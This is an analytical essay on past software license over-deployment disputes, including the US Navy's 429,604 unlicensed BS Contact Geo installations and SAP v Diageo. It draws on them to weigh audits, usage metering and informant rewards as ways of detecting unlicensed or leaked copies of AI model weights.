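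VMware sued Siemens in a federal court in Delaware on 21 March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Siemens Accused of Using Unlicensed VMware Data-Center Software* (2025). It wants damages and an order that Siemens stop using the allegedly unlicensed products. Siemens asked to move the case to Germany, but in the latest reported step the judge kept it in the United States. That procedural ruling doesn't settle whether Siemens used anything it hadn't paid for.

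### The Navy's 429,604 installations

The US Navy was even more open with its vendor. Bitmanagement, a small German company, makes BS Contact Geo, which displays 3D scenes. The Navy needed the program for SPIDERS 3D, its system for viewing naval bases and facilities. It bought one copy in 2006 for $990, 100 in 2008 for $30,000 and 18 in 2012 for $5,490, according to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021).

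Bitmanagement gave up its usual protection early on. Its customers normally had to contact the company for a license key for each computer, but the Navy couldn't approve software that required this for its secure network. Bitmanagement therefore supplied keys that worked on any machine, and later an installer that administrators could use on many computers at once. In 2011 it agreed that the Navy would track the licenses itself, using a program called Flexera on a Navy server. Flexera was supposed to limit simultaneous users to the number of licenses, which came to 38 after the 2012 purchase. A developer that puts a model on a classified network is likely to face the same reasonable-sounding requests.

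The Court of Federal Claims found in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2019) that the Navy wrote to Bitmanagement at least five times between August 2012 and July 2013 about its plans, which included installing the program on more than 350,000 computers. Bitmanagement raised no objection between 2011 and 2015. It answered one message with "thanks for the good news!" and mentioned the rollout in an offer to another customer.

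Bitmanagement was expecting a large order. Its *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment on Liability* (2018) quotes an October 2013 email in which the American reseller that handled the sales wrote that Bitmanagement had seen "100,000+ distributions" and thought a large check was on its way. The Navy discussed a contract worth up to $3.5 million in 2014 and ordered 88 more licenses through another reseller in 2015, but nobody filled that order. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

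The software company that sued the US Navy for piracy started with too high a count. Its complaint cited forwarded emails and put the number of computers at 558,466 or more, according to IBTimes UK's *US Navy faces $600m lawsuit over piracy*. The same number appears in the Navy's deployment schedule, which covered planned installations. The Navy later admitted to at least 429,604 installations on its main network, plus an unknown number on an overseas one.

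BS Contact Geo came as a standalone application and as a web browser plugin. SPIDERS 3D used the plugin, but the Navy had set up Flexera to track only the standalone application. Any number of people could have used the plugin at the same time without Flexera blocking any of them. Someone reading Flexera's records would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and the arrangement lasted three years.

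The failure decided the case twice. In 2019 the Court of Federal Claims found for the Navy, because Bitmanagement had authorized it to copy the program. The appeals court agreed in 2021 that there was an implied license, but held that it depended on the tracking, so the Navy had infringed Bitmanagement's copyright. Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85.9 million. The trial court instead worked out what license the two sides would have negotiated in 2013, based on how many people used the program:

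597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit upheld an award based on 597 individual users and 100 floating licenses.

The 597 was an estimate. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, so the court used the busier year's figure of 224 users for the third. Nobody had tracked use outside SPIDERS 3D. Crowell & Moring's *4 Lessons for Contractors From the Bitmanagement Saga* points out that the lack of tracking allowed the lawsuit to continue, but was also an important reason for the small award, since Bitmanagement couldn't prove how much the Navy had used its software.

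Bitmanagement also argued that having the program ready on every computer was worth something to the Navy. The trial judge found this idea appealing, but the company had never put a price on it. Another vendor, 4DD, did better in the same court, which in 2023 awarded it nearly $12 million for tens of thousands of unlicensed copies at the Defense Department. The award included "convenience fees" and an extra amount for willful infringement, according to *COFC Releases Decision on Damages Owed by DOD in Copyright Infringement Case* (2023). The government had argued that 4DD gave up its claim by signing a release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Thank you . . . for trusting us!* (2022). 4DD overcame that argument, but it had to spend years in court.

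### A remark by an Army official

In 2004 the US Army paid Apptricity, a Texas company, $4.5 million for software that tracks troops and supplies, according to Fox News' *US Army settles in $180 million software piracy case* (2015). The license covered five servers and 150 other devices.

Apptricity learned about the overuse by accident. According to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Government Caught Pirating Military Software, Settles For $50 Million*, an Army program director said during a strategic planning exercise in 2009 that thousands of devices used the software. The Army had installed it on 93 servers and more than 9,000 devices, about 60 times as many devices as it had paid for. Any controls Apptricity had in place had not revealed this in the five years since the sale.

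At Apptricity's prices of $1.35 million per server and $5,000 per device, those installations come to about $171 million. The company demanded at least $224.5 million in court, which presumably included other fees. It settled in November 2013 for $50 million. That amount also paid for licenses for future use, according to the company statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army Borrowed Logistics Software, Pays $50M to Apptricity* (2013), so only part of it was for past overuse.

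Apptricity's chief executive, Tim Garcia, blamed field commanders who were "focused on the mission-critical nature" of the software and joked that it had gone viral. He had reason to be generous because he wanted to keep the Army as a customer. In court, Apptricity had accused the government of infringing willfully and concealing it. Both accounts could be partly true if commanders never thought about licenses and officials later preferred not to raise the subject. But the program director clearly didn't think the number was a secret.

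### Diageo's online orders

SAP and the drinks company Diageo had a licensing dispute that didn't involve any extra copies of the software. Diageo had used SAP's business software since 2004 to manage its manufacturing, stock and finances, and SAP charged by the number of named users. By November 2015, Diageo had paid SAP between £50 million and £61 million, according to RPC's *Software licensing* (2017).

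Around 2012 Diageo added two systems built on Salesforce's platform. Connect let Diageo's customers place orders online instead of phoning a call center, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo in indirect licensing case*. Gen2 managed the work of its sales staff. Both systems exchanged data with the SAP software, although most of their users had presumably never seen an SAP screen. SAP argued that these people were still using its software and claimed a further £54,503,578, according to RPC's *Licensees beware*.

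In February 2017 the High Court in London sided with SAP. The court mainly considered whether the new systems could work without the SAP software, according to Hunton & Williams' *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP* (2017). It left the amount owed for a later hearing. The reports on the judgment don't explain how SAP found out about the two systems.

SAP v Diageo shows how a customer can run up a large licensing shortfall without meaning to. In TechCentral.ie's *SAP license fees due even indirect users, court says*, Robin Fry, a licensing consultant who followed the case, warned of "unpriced costs stacking up in the background" whenever another system triggers SAP's software. Mondaq's *Indirect Software Licensing SAP v Diageo 3 Years Later* adds that licenses now apply to technologies nobody had in mind when they signed them.

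The same thing could easily happen with a language model. A company with a license for 500 employees might connect the model to a chatbot on its public website, where 50,000 people use it. An auditor who counts servers would find the right number. A token count would probably show the jump in use, which makes this one of the few violations that metering detects better than an inspection.

### Rewards for informants

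For years, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, has advertised rewards of up to $1 million in the United States to people who report a company for using unlicensed software. The reward depends on how much the company pays, so only a very large settlement would earn the maximum. The Alliance has described current and former employees as its main source of leads.

The Alliance starts with tips because it advertises for them and, as a trade group, has no software of its own in customers' data centers. A vendor with an audit clause and a license server would find its cases in other ways, so the Alliance's experience doesn't show that most overuse comes to light through informants. Informants can also be wrong or may want to hurt a former employer, so the Alliance still has to check what they report.

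For model weights, informants may be more useful than audits. A coworker may know that an administrator keeps a copy on a portable drive, which no inventory script will find. Informants are more likely to come forward when more people know about the copying. If five employees know that their company has passed a model to an affiliate, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If an administrator copies the file alone and tells nobody, there is no one to report it. Rewards for informants are therefore best suited to deliberate transfers by the customer, which the other methods are worst at detecting.

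### Audit surveys and piracy estimates

Audits are common, at least among customers of the vendors that audit most. In a 2025 survey of 500 IT asset managers at companies using Oracle's version of Java, 73% said they had faced an audit in the previous three years, or about 35% a year if the risk was the same every year. Azul, which ran the survey with the trade body ITAM Forum, sells a competing version of Java and benefits when Oracle's customers worry about audits. The respondents also manage licenses for a living, so they probably work at larger companies than average. The 35% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for companies in general.

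The amounts companies pay are harder to establish, because most settlements are confidential and surveys depend on what respondents are willing to report. The five disputes don't help much, because the amounts range from $154,400 to $50 million and vendors don't usually go to court over routine shortfalls.

The Business Software Alliance tried for many years to measure all unlicensed software, including overuse that nobody had detected. In its last large survey, it estimated that 37% of the software on personal computers worldwide was unlicensed in 2017. For each country, researchers multiplied the estimated number of computers in use by the estimated number of programs on an average computer, then subtracted the programs that sales figures and free software could account for. They treated the rest as unlicensed.

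Estimating unlicensed software by subtracting legitimate programs from the total installed magnifies errors in the total. Suppose a survey finds that a country's million computers have ten programs each, and six million of those ten million programs are legitimate. Then four million, or 40%, are unlicensed. If the computers really average nine programs each, only three million, or 33%, are unlicensed. An error of about a tenth in the survey's average changes the number of unlicensed programs by a quarter.

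The harshest criticism was of the Alliance's estimates of financial losses. The Alliance multiplied the number of unlicensed programs by their normal prices and for years called the result the industry's losses, which assumed that everyone with an unlicensed copy would otherwise have paid full price. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that experts doubted this assumption and the way the Alliance applied results from surveyed countries to others. Later editions called the figure the commercial value of unlicensed software. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because many companies have moved to subscriptions and online services where the vendor controls access.

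This method would not work for leaked weights, because it needs many copies in ordinary use by people who will mention them in a survey. A competitor with one stolen model will not report it.

### Looking for a single copy

The overuse in these cases lasted for years and involved many machines or users. The Navy had BS Contact Geo on its computers from July 2013 until September 2016, so any annual inspection in that period would have found it. But copying the 41.4-gigabyte Miqu file to a portable drive at 400 megabytes a second takes less than two minutes, and the copy may then exist for years outside the machines that the auditor has a right to examine.

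An audit is also less likely to find unlicensed copies when there are fewer of them. Suppose an auditor thoroughly examines 20 of a customer's 1,000 servers, chosen at random. If 100 servers have an unlicensed copy of the model, the auditor has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one server has an unlicensed copy, the chance is 2%, and the auditor would need to examine 880 servers to raise it to 88%.

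Auditors also accept small errors that a developer worried about leaks couldn't accept. The Navy admitted to 429,604 installations, while Bitmanagement's claim for damages used 429,567. At $200 per copy, the 37 missing copies were worth $7,400, which made no practical difference in an $85.9 million case. But if the program had been a closed model, any of those 37 copies could have been the source of a leak.

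The gap was much bigger for removals. According to the government, the Navy uninstalled the software 250,403 times, about 179,000 fewer than the 429,604 installations. There may be an innocent explanation, since the installations were counted over three years and the Navy presumably replaced many computers in that time. That is good enough for a license dispute, because a program on a scrapped computer has no users, but for model weights someone would have to find out what happened to the disks.

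Vendors learned about the overuse in these cases largely because the customers weren't hiding it. Siemens sent VMware a list because it wanted support, and the Navy sent Bitmanagement its schedule because it believed it had permission. The Army's program director mentioned the number of devices in the course of his or her work. By contrast, an employee who takes a model home knows not to mention it in a support request, and a company that passes weights to a partner will leave that installation off its declaration.

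Of the five cases, Nike's alleged use of pirated keys comes closest to deliberate concealment, and an audit did find the overuse. This is some evidence that auditors can catch people who have cheated a license check. But whoever installed the keys needed the software on Nike's own machines, where employees could use it for their jobs. Someone who steals model weights doesn't need to use them on the customer's machines, because the weights are more useful elsewhere.

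### Deterrence and better records

The main benefit of audits may be one that the cases don't show, which is deterring overuse by customers who expect an inspection. But the financial incentive to comply is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a customer avoids buying $1 million of licenses and would have to buy them at 125% of the price if an audit found the shortfall. The expected cost of cheating is $1.25 million multiplied by the chance of being caught, which is less than $1 million unless that chance is at least 80%. In Bitmanagement's case there was no surcharge, because the court awarded what it thought the Navy would have agreed to pay in the first place. Legal fees and embarrassment also discourage cheating, and courts can award more when infringement is willful, as the extra compensation that 4DD received shows.

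There is little direct evidence that audits or lawsuits deter unlicensed use. The Alliance's estimate of the unlicensed share fell from 43% in 2013 to 37% in 2017, but the spread of subscriptions could explain the drop just as well as audits could. The Army's $50 million settlement became public four months after the Navy started its rollout, and the Navy left the software on its computers for almost three more years. This isn't strong evidence against deterrence, because the Navy thought it was following an agreement. Being sued does seem to have influenced the Navy. It removed the program two months after Bitmanagement sued, then put it back on 34 computers, which was within its 38 licenses.

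An employee who leaks a model has less to fear from an audit than the company does, because the company pays for any license shortfall. Logging file access should be a better deterrent, because the leak might be traced to the employee.

Better records are a more convincing benefit. A company that expects an audit has a reason to list the machines that hold the model and the people who can read it, and to delete unneeded test copies, which leaves fewer places to steal the weights from. If a copy leaks, investigators can start from the list. Customers may not keep such records without being pushed, since even a company as large as Siemens sent VMware two different lists within two months. But without a comparison of companies before and after an audit, these cases can't show how much audits help.

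Known cases also can't establish a detection rate, because undetected violations leave no court records. Five known disputes could represent five of six violations or five of 5,000. For over-deployment, a vendor could estimate the rate by comparing two independent sources. Suppose informants correctly report 20 customers for overuse, and routine audits had already caught 12 of them. The audits' detection rate is then about 60%. If the audits caught 180 customers in total, about 300 customers were overusing the software. This estimate works only if the customers informants report are neither easier nor harder for audits to catch than other customers who overuse the software.

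Developers don't have a second source like that for leaks, but they could test their auditors. With a customer's permission, a developer could have someone hide a copy of a harmless model file, as a leaker might, and then send in auditors who don't know about it. If the auditors missed 20 out of 20 such copies, the developer could be 95% confident that the auditors' detection rate for that kind of copy was below 14%.
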